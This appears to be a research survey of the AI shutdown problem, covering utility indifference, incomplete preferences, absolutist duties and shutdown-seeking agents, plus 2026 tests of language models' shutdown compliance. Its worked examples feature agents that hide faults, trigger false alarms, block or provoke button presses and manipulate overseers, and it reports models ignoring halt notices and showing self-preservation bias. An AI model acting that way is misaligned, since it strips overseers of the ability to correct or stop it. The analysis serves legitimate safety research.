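Carey and Everitt do not ban attempts to manipulate people, because they want to avoid having to define intent. Their standard therefore allows some manipulation. In their example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

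The standard also drops Desiderata 3 and 5. A system that always switches itself off satisfies all three conditions, provided that switching off is harmless. To make the system pursue a task as well, Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a reward subject to the conditions. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility, and Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who could specify that utility could just build an agent to maximize it.

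### A duty limited to certain circumstances

Thorstad instead requires shutdown only in certain circumstances, C. In C, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests. It must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The request can take any form, not just a button press. Thorstad limits C because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. In most of his paper, C covers only cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, since he is assessing an argument that AI threatens human survival.

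The restriction suits that purpose but makes a poor test of a design. Suppose programmers ask an agent to stop 100 times, and its plan would have been catastrophic on one of those occasions. An agent that obeyed only that one request would pass. Unlike an agent that obeys all 100, it would have to recognize the dangerous case, and the programmers may be pressing the button because they distrust its judgement.

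Thorstad drops the ban on agents causing shutdown requests so that an agent can encourage its own shutdown before a catastrophe. But without the ban, an agent could damage property to provoke a request, then shut down promptly, and still satisfy both of his shutdown clauses. Only the requirement that it pursue its goals competently might rule this out. Keeping the ban but exempting truthful warnings would meet his concern.

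He also argues that a request can itself give an agent a reason to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may treat a request as evidence of danger. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 if all goes well and −10,000 in a catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, the expected value of carrying on falls from about 90 to −405, and the agent shuts down.

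This works only if the agent's utility function counts the catastrophe as bad. In Carey's game, the faulty agent values the risky route at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and shutting down at 0, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it prefer to shut down. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be so unconcerned with human preferences needs to argue for that expectation. This is a reasonable demand when predicting how agents will turn out, but Desideratum 1 is most important for agents that have turned out badly, and they are the least likely to treat a request as a reason to stop.

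### How tests on language models define compliance

Tests on language models in 2026 differed in what they counted as a shutdown request and as compliance. Biyani and colleagues inserted a signed message into the record of an unfinished task and counted a model as complying if it returned the command TERMINATE. Postponing, refusing or continuing to work counted as non-compliance, at rates of up to 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 but 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks. Like the predicate Sh, this measures whether the model chooses a shutdown action, not whether any process stops for good. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent halt notices to models during a server check and counted them as stopping only if they issued no further commands. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, acknowledged all 20 notices placed in the conversation but obeyed none.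 Two other tests may reveal a bias towards self-preservation, but they cannot show whether a model meets Desideratum 1, because they involve no shutdown request. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the same software upgrade from the position of the system facing replacement and from that of its proposed successor. In most of the 23 models, the assigned role overrode the merits of the upgrade more than 40% of the time. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a user is only considering whether to shut down an AI system, and a reply counts as shutdown avoidance if it resists the shutdown by raising practical-sounding objections.

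## Does the agent avoid causing or preventing the press?

Desiderata 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. The paperclip agent, for example, blocked its button when the reward for shutdown was small and sought a press when the reward was large. Soares and colleagues analyse this simple mixture of U_N and U_S, in which the agent receives a fixed reward c for shutting down after a press.

### A fixed reward for shutdown

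Suppose an agent runs a factory and has three possible first actions. If it simply works, production is worth 10 without a press, and the chance of a press is 50%. If it hides a fault from the programmers, the effort lowers production to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. If it sets off false alarms, production is again worth 9, but the chance of a press rises to 90%. The expected utilities are:

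work: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c

hide the fault: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c

set off alarms: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

The agent prefers hiding the fault to working if c is below 7.75, and prefers setting off alarms to working if c is above 10.25. Theorems 1 and 2 generalize this result. When an action reduces production, the agent will always prefer it to the default at a low enough reward if the action makes a press less likely, or at a high enough reward if it makes a press more likely.

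The upper threshold is much closer to 10 than the lower one because the agent loses the unit of production only if nobody presses the button. That happens 90% of the time after it hides the fault but only 10% of the time after the alarms. Causing a press therefore loses less expected production here than preventing one, and raising c 0.25 above 10 is enough to make it worthwhile.

Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the highest U_N available without a press, which is 10 in this example. Working is then worth 10, hiding the fault 9.1 and setting off alarms 9.9, so the agent works. It would also work with any other c between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range narrows as the two manipulative actions reduce U_N by less. If they reduce it by 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. If they don't reduce it at all, c has to be exactly 10.

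Even with c = 10, U gives the agent no reason to avoid burning down the factory in front of the programmers. An action that makes a press certain has an expected utility of exactly 10, whatever it does to production, because the agent is sure to receive the reward. The fire therefore has the same expected utility as working. U does not incentivize the fire in the sense used in the theorems, because that would require a higher expected utility.

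The balance can also be lost when circumstances change. If a windfall doubles the value of production, working is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, while hiding the fault is worth 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2, so the agent hides the fault. If a loss instead halves the value of production, working is worth 7.5 and setting off alarms is worth 9.45, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. Utility indifference restores the balance by recalculating the value of a press for each action. Whether that satisfies Desiderata 2 and 3 depends on what "prevent" and "cause" mean.

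### Four readings

The two desiderata can be read in at least four ways:

- **No payment:** the agent never accepts a lower v_N in exchange for a different chance of a press.
- **No preference:** the agent does not prefer a press to no press, or the reverse.
- **No effect:** the agent leaves the chance of a press where some default action would have left it.
- **No intention:** the agent does not act in order to change the chance of a press.

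Theorem 4 captures the no-payment reading. This reading is easy to confuse with having no preference, and some authors define one by the other. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post, takes "no preference" between two outcomes to mean that the agent will not give up anything to get one rather than the other. The difference matters in testing. With c = 8, the factory agent expects 9 from working, 8.9 from hiding the fault and 8.1 from setting off alarms. It therefore works, and an observer sees neither manipulation. But it still prefers carrying on, worth 10, to a press, worth 8, and would hide the fault if the expected value of doing so rose above 9. To establish that an agent would never give up value to cause or prevent the press, an evaluator has to consider every amount it might have to give up, including amounts that were not tested.

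The no-effect reading fits the wording of the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* and Nayebi's measure of the off switch. It differs from keeping the chance of a press constant. A newspaper story about another company's accident might raise the chance of a press from 50% to 70%. An agent that must have no effect would leave the programmers alone, but an agent that must keep the chance constant would have to calm them down, which is a way of preventing a press.

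### Three test cases

Suppose the factory agent can follow a rushed plan, worth 10 with a 50% chance of a press, or a careful plan, worth 12 with a 20% chance because the programmers like what they see. Choosing the careful plan sacrifices no v_N and requires no preference about the button. The no-intention reading also allows it if the agent chose it for the extra production. But if the rushed plan is the default, the no-effect reading, taken strictly, rules out the careful plan because doing the job well makes a press less likely. The agent could choose it only if it also worried the programmers enough to bring the chance of a press back to 50%.

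Next, suppose the agent passes within reach of its button and can press it without losing any production. Theorem 4 compares actions with different values of v_N, so it does not apply to this tie. The no-payment reading allows the press, and only the no-effect reading clearly forbids it. An agent with no preference may choose either way. If it breaks ties at random, ten such opportunities give it a 99.9% chance of pressing at least once.

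In the third case, which comes from the 2015 paper, an agent takes extra care over a new subagent, and this reassures the programmers. With the numbers used earlier, the extra care lowers v_N from 100 to 95 and makes a press less likely, so the no-payment reading forbids it. Adopting that reading therefore makes Desideratum 4 harder to satisfy. The no-effect reading also forbids the extra care. An agent with no preference about the press may still take it if U rewards obedient subagents for some other reason, and the no-intention reading allows it if that reason explains the choice.

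| Reading | Careful work that reassures the programmers | A free press | Costly care over a subagent that reassures them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No preference | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No effect | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No intention | Allowed if done for the production | Allowed if chosen at random | Allowed if done for the subagent's obedience |

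Most people presumably want to allow the careful work and the care over the subagent but forbid the free press. None of the four readings does this alone. One solution is to add a tie-breaking rule to the no-intention reading, so that if two actions are otherwise equally good, the agent takes the one that changes the chance of a press less.

Intentions can be hard to establish, however. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines an AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The AI may be doing its job, or it may be bribing its owner not to press the button. Another commenter suggests inspecting the AI's reasoning to see whether it counted the lower chance of a press as a point in favour of the plan. The first commenter replies that this may not settle the matter, since a revolutionary can end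 up in power without consciously seeking it.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. One node stands for the agent's decision, at least one other for its utility, and the rest for other parts of the world, such as the button. Arrows run from causes to effects. In the formal definition by Everitt and colleagues, the instrumental control incentive described earlier exists on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is an alternative decision d such that

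E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here pa is what the agent observes before deciding. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

With c = 8, the factory agent's best action is to work, which is worth 9. If it kept working but the chance of a press fell to 10%, as if it had hidden the fault, its expected value would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. The two values differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the press, even though it doesn't act on that incentive under the current payoffs.

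Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The diagram alone therefore rules out the incentive in designs without such a chain. In designs with one, some utilities and probabilities produce an incentive and others may not, so an evaluator needs to know them too. Utility indifference leaves the chain in place and relies on the correction term to cancel its effect. This works in the factory example, where a press is equally likely whether the work goes well or badly, but fails in the coin scheme, where the agent gains by arranging for a press after bad luck.

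Of the four readings, the definition comes closest to "no intention", because it ignores side effects such as the loss of the button's cable to a conveyor belt. It also has the same weakness as that reading when actions tie. With c = 10, burning down the factory is optimal, but so is working, and the press makes no difference to the utility of an agent that works. The condition therefore fails for at least one optimal policy, so there is no incentive under the definition.

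### Testing for intention

An instrumental control incentive depends on what the agent could gain by influencing a variable, whereas an intention depends on why the agent chose a particular action. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

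A fuller version of the definition covers agents that need several reasons to act. It identifies the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen plan. The test can then distinguish two agents that both choose the careful plan. Suppose the first gets nothing for shutting down, so the careful plan is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and the rushed plan 0.5 × 10 = 5. Guaranteeing the higher production raises the rushed plan's value to 6, and guaranteeing the lower chance of a press instead raises it to 8. Its value reaches 9.6 only with both guarantees, so the agent intends both to produce more and to avoid a press. For the second agent, which uses utility indifference, guaranteeing the higher production is enough to raise the rushed plan's value from 10 to 12, once the correction term is recalculated, so this agent intends only to produce more.

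Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which does not require knowing the agent's utility function. The evaluator guarantees that an outcome will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. Under this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user help.

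But the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. The same problem could arise if an evaluator told a model that nobody would press its shutdown button and then watched for a change in behaviour.

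### Side effects on the overseers

An agent that does not intend to prevent a press may still make one less likely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore add a condition they call stability: actions not aimed at a sensitive part of the world must be unlikely to damage it. They illustrate the difference between incentive and effect with an agent fetching an ice cream. The short path is worth 10 but a person is standing in the way, and the long path is worth only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues' agent plans as if the person's position were fixed, so it has nothing to gain from pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

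A second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to users, whose preferences shift towards whatever it shows them. Removing the system's incentive to change these preferences slowed the shift but did not stop it. Even a system that chose articles at random caused some change, so the users' preferences were not stable in the required sense.

Programmers' willingness to press the button may not be stable. Suppose the factory agent writes shorter reports because long ones take time away from production. The programmers then notice fewer faults and press the button less often. The agent has no incentive to control the press and did not intend to prevent one, so it satisfies the no-intention reading, but its overseers are less able to use the button. Carey and Everitt similarly criticize indifference methods for giving an agent no reason to keep its overseer properly informed.

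### An absolute duty not to interfere

Some authors give up on making the agent indifferent. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers it nearly impossible to balance the incentives and proposes absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. The agent would prefer that nobody press its button, but it would have a duty not to interfere with a press and a duty to comply with one.

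Duty has lexical priority over expected value, which only breaks ties. It is hard to decide how much risk of violating a duty to allow. If the duty ruled out every action with any chance of damaging the button, the agent could hardly do anything, but if it ruled out only actions certain to damage the button, the agent could take large risks. Barrington proposes calculating how badly each action is expected to violate the agent's duties and then rounding the result.

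Suppose interfering with the button counts as −10 and the agent rounds to the nearest whole number. A repair with a 3% chance of cutting the button's cable scores −0.3, which rounds to 0, so the agent may do it if the repair is valuable enough. A repair with a 30% chance scores −3, so the agent rejects it if any other option scores 0. Small risks can still add up, since twenty repairs at 3% each have a 46% chance of cutting the cable at least once. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent accumulates risk.

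This design solves the problem of balance. Even multiplying the value of production by a million does not change how the agent compares duties, so a windfall gives it no new reason to interfere. Barrington also shows that such an agent does not maximize expected value. The 2015 desiderata are requirements on a utility function, so they do not apply directly to the agent, although Soares and colleagues acknowledged that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

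The duty is a weaker answer to their other worry, about systems that want to resist their creators but cannot. Barrington's agent wants to avoid a press, and he concedes that it will be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties. He replies that this reduces corrigibility to the more general task of specifying duties precisely and training them into the system. A duty improves on a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, but it can be just as badly defined. In particular, someone must decide whether "interfering" includes doing careful work that reassures the programmers, which again requires choosing between the four readings.

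One of the training methods Barrington suggests illustrates the problem. It uses two modules, one that proposes valuable actions and one that vetoes any that are too likely to violate a duty. He argues that the first module will learn to assign no value to actions that the second would veto. But the first module would still have an incentive to find harmful actions that the second wrongly approves. Soares and colleagues consider it dangerous to run such a search even if it is expected to fail.

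### Agents that seek shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's only final goal. To get useful work from the agent, its designers put obstacles between it and its shutdown button. They might, for example, lock the button in a safe and give the agent access in return for completing tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using that skill against people. The goal therefore also serves as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the same idea by analogy with a safety valve that opens when pressure gets too high. He argues that giving the agent this goal addresses a flaw in plans to shut down a system once it becomes too capable, which is that the system may by then be able to prevent shutdown.

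Such an agent has no reason to prevent a press, so it satisfies Desideratum 2 under most readings. It violates Desideratum 3 by design. It could still pass Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, which has no such requirement.

Soares and colleagues worried that an agent with a strong incentive to be shut down, but no access to its button, would do harm to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson divide this into two worries, that the agent may be dangerous and that people may have to shut it down so often that it is useless. Their main reply is that the design fails safely. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself shut down, its designers shut it down, change its environment and try again.

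They also suggest punishing bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can barely function, without turning it off. Suppose finishing a task earns the agent a full shutdown within a day, while causing trouble leaves it barely functioning for a week before it is fully shut down. If it wants to shut down as soon as possible, it does the task. To avoid losing useful work, developers could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods and then deploy agents with other goals, though the deployed agents would lack the tripwire.

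These replies are convincing for an agent whose worst option is an unpleasant picture. They are weaker if the first attempt to provoke a press could do serious harm, because the designers learn from the failure only after it has happened. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that tries to disempower humanity before shutting down, in case someone blocks its first attempt to shut down. They answer that people could let it shut down. But if people shut down any agent that threatens them, threats become an effective way for the agent to achieve its goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to design suitable environments for superintelligent agents, but think this would be difficult to show.

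Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist being given a different goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down. They present the design as a route to safety that does not require corrigibility.

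## What the impossibility results assume about neutrality

Some authors argue that no ordinary utility maximizer can satisfy Desiderata 2, 3 and 5 together. They define neutrality about whether the shutdown button is pressed differently in their proofs, so one proof may rule out a design that another does not.

### One utility for each outcome

The simplest argument comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in the forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose a factory agent can end up with 10 units of production and no button press (A1), 12 units and no button press (A2), or a button press (B). A useful agent will give up something to move from A1 to A2. A neutral agent, as Wentworth defines it, will give up nothing to swap B for either of them, or either of them for B. If each outcome has a single utility, B must have the same utility as both A1 and A2, because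 otherwise the agent would give up something to move from the worse outcome to the better one. But A2 has a higher utility than A1, so B cannot match both.

The argument requires either exchanges that cost very little or a wide range of outcomes. If every exchange costs 1.5 and B is worth 11, the agent pays to move from A1 to A2 because it gains 2, but refuses every exchange involving B because it would gain at most 1. If it can also reach an unpressed outcome worth 14, it will pay 1.5 to avoid a press and gain 3. Wentworth therefore assumes that the agent faces enough different pairs of pressed and unpressed outcomes.

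This argument does not apply to the 2015 correction term because the term gives B more than one utility. U is defined over the whole sequence, including the first action, so a press is worth 10 after a plan that would have produced 10 units and 12 after a plan that would have produced 12. B is therefore treated as two outcomes, each worth the same as its unpressed counterpart, and the agent still maximizes expected utility.

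However, the value of a shutdown now depends on production that never took place. Suppose the agent loses access to a machine it would have used later in the 12-unit plan, so that the plan could produce only 9 units. The value of a press after that plan falls from 12 to 9, although the shutdown itself is the same. The agent used to rank this press above a press after the 10-unit plan and now ranks it below.

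### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. In his version of the problem, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice affects only the probability of a press, so the agent gives up nothing else by manipulating the button. It therefore tries to prevent a press if it prefers carrying on, even slightly, and tries to cause one if it prefers a press.

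The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. Thornley calls this Option Set Independence.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts its own next choice.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between prospects that it values equally.
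- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

An agent with no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed would escape the First Theorem. The Second Theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects and one improves slightly, the agent prefers the improved one. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, where a lack of preference can persist after such a change. For example, someone may have no preference between a job in Lisbon and one in Oslo, and still have none after the Oslo employer adds $500 to the salary.

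Thornley's example applies Wentworth's argument on a larger scale. An agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30.

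The Third Theorem addresses the objection that manipulating a button usually requires giving something up. It assumes completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence, and that two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to accept less now for more later in at least some cases. Thornley proves that such an agent will sometimes accept lower utility early on to prevent or cause a later button press.

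Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day of finding nothing before shutdown makes no difference to it. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on. A more patient agent, which would give up 90 facts today for 101 tomorrow, will give up 90 to avoid shutdown. Making agents less patient reduces how much they will give up to influence the button, but it also makes them less useful.

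These theorems leave open a solution, but they show that a design has to violate at least one condition. Thornley classes agents with a correction term as violating Option Set Independence. The lost machine shows why, because the ranking of two shutdowns changed due to an option the agent would have used only if nobody had pressed the button.

Developers could also train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley has doubts about this, as he does about penalties for blocking the button, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was trained against, or find an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh the dislike.

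Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Once people have asked, an agent that cares about their preferences has a reason not to touch the button, and the third of the six conditions fails. But Desiderata 2 and 3 also apply before any request, when an agent can disable its button without defying anyone's instruction.

### Neutrality and sensible betting

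The 2023 forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* defines neutrality about an event by comparing actions in two cases, one where the event happens and one where it does not. Its *weak indifference* condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if that action has higher expected utility in both cases, regardless of how the two actions affect the event's probability. Its *sane pure bets* condition requires the agent to prefer the action with higher expected utility when both actions make the event equally likely.

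The proof uses the example of an agent that is betting on a war between Northland and Southland and is supposed to be neutral about who wins. The agent sends its bet by a courier, who is likely to persuade whichever king he visits to surrender. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
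|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second, because the third is better by 0.1 whoever wins. Sane betting also requires it to prefer the fourth row to the third, and weak indifference requires it to prefer the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

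If the event is a press and the utility is U_N, weak indifference is one way to formalize Desiderata 2 and 3, and sane betting is one way to formalize Desideratum 5. The 2015 design satisfies weak indifference but not sane betting. An agent with this design would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. Agents whose designs use do(no press) can accept the same kind of bet.

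Whether this counts as an impossibility result for the 2015 list depends on how we read the word "otherwise" in Desideratum 5. To bet sanely, the agent must count U_N whether or not the button is pressed. If Desideratum 5 applies only when nobody presses the button, it doesn't cover the million lost paperclips, and the foolish bet violates none of the five requirements.

A commenter on the post argues that sane betting is undesirable in a corrigible agent. An AI whose task is to raise human intelligence could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people never want to shut the AI down. If a button press is almost impossible either way and the virus scores higher on U_N, sane betting requires the AI to release the virus. The condition treats the two actions as equally harmless with respect to shutdown because a press is equally likely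 after both, even though the virus makes a press unlikely by taking away people's ability to decide.

### Results that fix the value of shutdown

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of environments. In each environment, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, some catastrophic states give a positive reward, and the agent can rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice the highest normal one. If normal rewards go up to 10 per step, the agent can get more than 20 per step by tampering, or nothing by shutting down. This is a good reason to distrust a plain reward maximizer. But fixing the reward for shutdown at 0 rules out a correction term, so the result does not show that every attempt to balance the two outcomes must fail.

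Benavoli and colleagues add a requirement of independence to the problem, in a paper from December 2025. The agent's ranking of task outcomes must not depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of shutting down against staying on must not depend on the task. They compare the shutdown command to an emergency stop, which has the same value whatever the machine is making. With independence, the utility function is a sum,

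ν(a, x) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x),

where a is 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it stays on, and x is the task outcome.

They also require that the agent never block a shutdown that people have requested and never cause one that people have not requested. The first requirement implies ν₁(1) > ν₁(0), and the second implies ν₁(1) < ν₁(0). Both can hold only if ν₁ depends on what people have requested. For example, the agent could receive a bonus for following the instruction. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks, which is another reason to give the instruction lexical priority, as they do.

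The resulting agent is obedient but not neutral, because it strongly prefers whichever state people have asked for. Setting ν₁(0) equal to ν₁(1) would make it neutral in this model, but it would then block a shutdown whenever blocking helped with the task. The model also begins after people have decided what to ask for, so its requirement about blocking is closer to Desideratum 1 than to Desideratum 2 and does not cover an agent that persuades people not to ask. Benavoli and colleagues also warn that an agent may fail to learn the right utility function from examples. If the examples leave out what people asked for, the agent learns a fixed preference for staying on or shutting down, and tries to prevent or cause a button press accordingly.

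### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole history, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer more production to less when two trajectories have the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

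In this proposal, having no preference means choosing at random when offered a direct choice. Wentworth explicitly does not use that definition, because his argument concerns what an agent will give up. Thornley connects the two by adding the condition that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Someone equally happy with any prize in a raffle, for example, has no reason to bribe the organizer. In 2025 he used POST and some additional conditions to derive the stronger result that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

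Suppose the factory agent makes 10 units today and 10 more tomorrow if it is still running, and has a 90% chance of being shut down tonight. Blocking the shutdown button reduces today's output by one unit and lowers that chance to 10%. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18 units if it does and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 if it doesn't. A POST-agent compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length. If shutdown comes tonight, leaving the button alone gives 10 units and blocking it gives 9. If shutdown comes later, leaving it alone gives 20 and blocking it gives 19. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases. The agent does not choose at random here, because each length is possible under both actions.

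This argument requires resisting shutdown to use some resources, which Thornley expects to be true almost always. It also covers only deliberate interference with shutdown. Suppose an agent will produce 10 units if it is shut down tonight and 20 if it isn't. Stealing materials would raise those totals to 11 and 21, but would also make shutdown tonight 99% likely. The agent steals because it produces more in either case, even though it isn't trying to cause a shutdown. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down without resistance and retrain it.

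Thorstad criticizes the proposal for reducing performance. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured neutrality as

−Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l), summed over the possible lengths l.

With two possible run lengths, the neutrality score is 1 if the agent reaches each length half the time and 0 if it always reaches the same one. The usefulness score compares the coins collected with the most available in a run of that length. Suppose a short run yields at most 1 coin and a long run at most 9. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 9, while one that picks a length at random and then plays perfectly averages 5, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad points out that the loss from choosing at random can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

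Part of this loss follows from Desideratum 2, since the extra coins go only to agents that postpone their own shutdown. Separately, the neutrality score is a problem because it gives 0 to an agent that never touches the delay button and the maximum to one that delays its shutdown half the time. The score measures random choice, which Thornley regards as a step in training towards agents that will not give anything up to influence shutdown. A high score on the grid is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent meets Desideratum 2.

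### Trammelling

Incomplete preferences have another weakness, known as trammelling. Suppose that, in Wentworth's example with three outcomes, the factory agent would get A1 (10 units) in 30 of 100 possible cases, A2 (12 units) in 20 and a press in 50. It then arranges a press in 20 of the A1 cases and prevents one in 20 of the press cases, which become A2. A press still happens in 50 cases, but A1 now happens in only 10 and A2 in 40. An agent that prefers A2 to A1 and has no preference about the press would count this as an improvement.

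Whether this violates Desiderata 2 and 3 depends on whether they concern the total chance of a press or each case separately. Two of the four readings described earlier, "no payment" and "no effect", allow the scheme because they concern the chance of a press, which has not changed. Under the ordinary meaning of the words, the scheme is not allowed, because the agent prevented a press that people were going to make in 20 cases and caused one that they were not going to make in another 20. As a commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains, the button exists so that people can choose when to press it, and two wrong outcomes do not cancel out. Soares and colleagues likewise counted the coin-toss scheme as a violation of Desideratum 3. An evaluator should therefore apply both desiderata case by case.

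In a comment on the same post, Thornley accepts that agents with incomplete preferences may come to behave as if their preferences were complete, which is called trammelling. An agent that considers each trade in isolation might exchange A2 for B and then B for A1, with no preference between the options in either trade, and end up worse off than it started. It can avoid this by planning never to accept A1 after giving up A2, but it then acts as though it preferred B to A1. He argues that this will not lead the agent to resist shutdown, because trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none but cannot reverse one it already has. The agent already prefers not to resist because resistance uses up resources, as in the example where leaving the button alone gave 10 instead of 9 and 20 instead of 19.

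That answer works when interference makes the agent worse off at every length, but Wentworth's scheme makes the agent better off when there is no press. Before the exchange, the agent averages (30 × 10 + 20 × 12) / 50 = 10.8 units in the cases without a press. Afterwards it averages (10 × 10 + 40 × 12) / 50 = 11.6. If the scheme uses up 0.1 units in every case, the agent loses 0.1 when there is a press but still gains 0.7 when there is not. It no longer clearly prefers to leave the button alone, and if it gives the two lengths equal weight, it will carry out the scheme.

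Thornley recognizes that his argument can fail when the time of shutdown is evidence about how well the agent will do. He expects such cases to matter little, but his main example is an agent that treats its own survival as a sign of its power. Wentworth's agent creates the evidence itself, by making sure that the shutdown button is pressed in the cases that go badly for it. This is managing the news, the same flaw that made the 2015 design fail, and giving up completeness does not remove it.

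## What should the agent assume about the button while it pursues its goal?

Desideratum 5 requires a U-agent to maximize U_N "otherwise", but does not specify how likely the agent should assume a press to be. The agent needs some figure, because a press affects how much U_N it can expect. Suppose the real chance is 20%. The agent could plan on that basis, consider only the cases in which nobody presses the button, or plan as if something outside the world were holding the button up. Depending on the assumption, the same agent may disable its button, build a machine to press it, or leave it alone.

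### The semicolon and the bar

Soares and colleagues consider only the cases without a press. By Theorem 4, their U-agent ranks its first actions by

v_N(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1].

In this formula, the action a1 comes after the semicolon, which means that the agent treats it as something it chooses. The agent works out what would follow from a1 without taking the fact that it is doing a1 as evidence about the world. It treats "no press", which comes after the bar, as information and averages over the cases where the button is not pressed.

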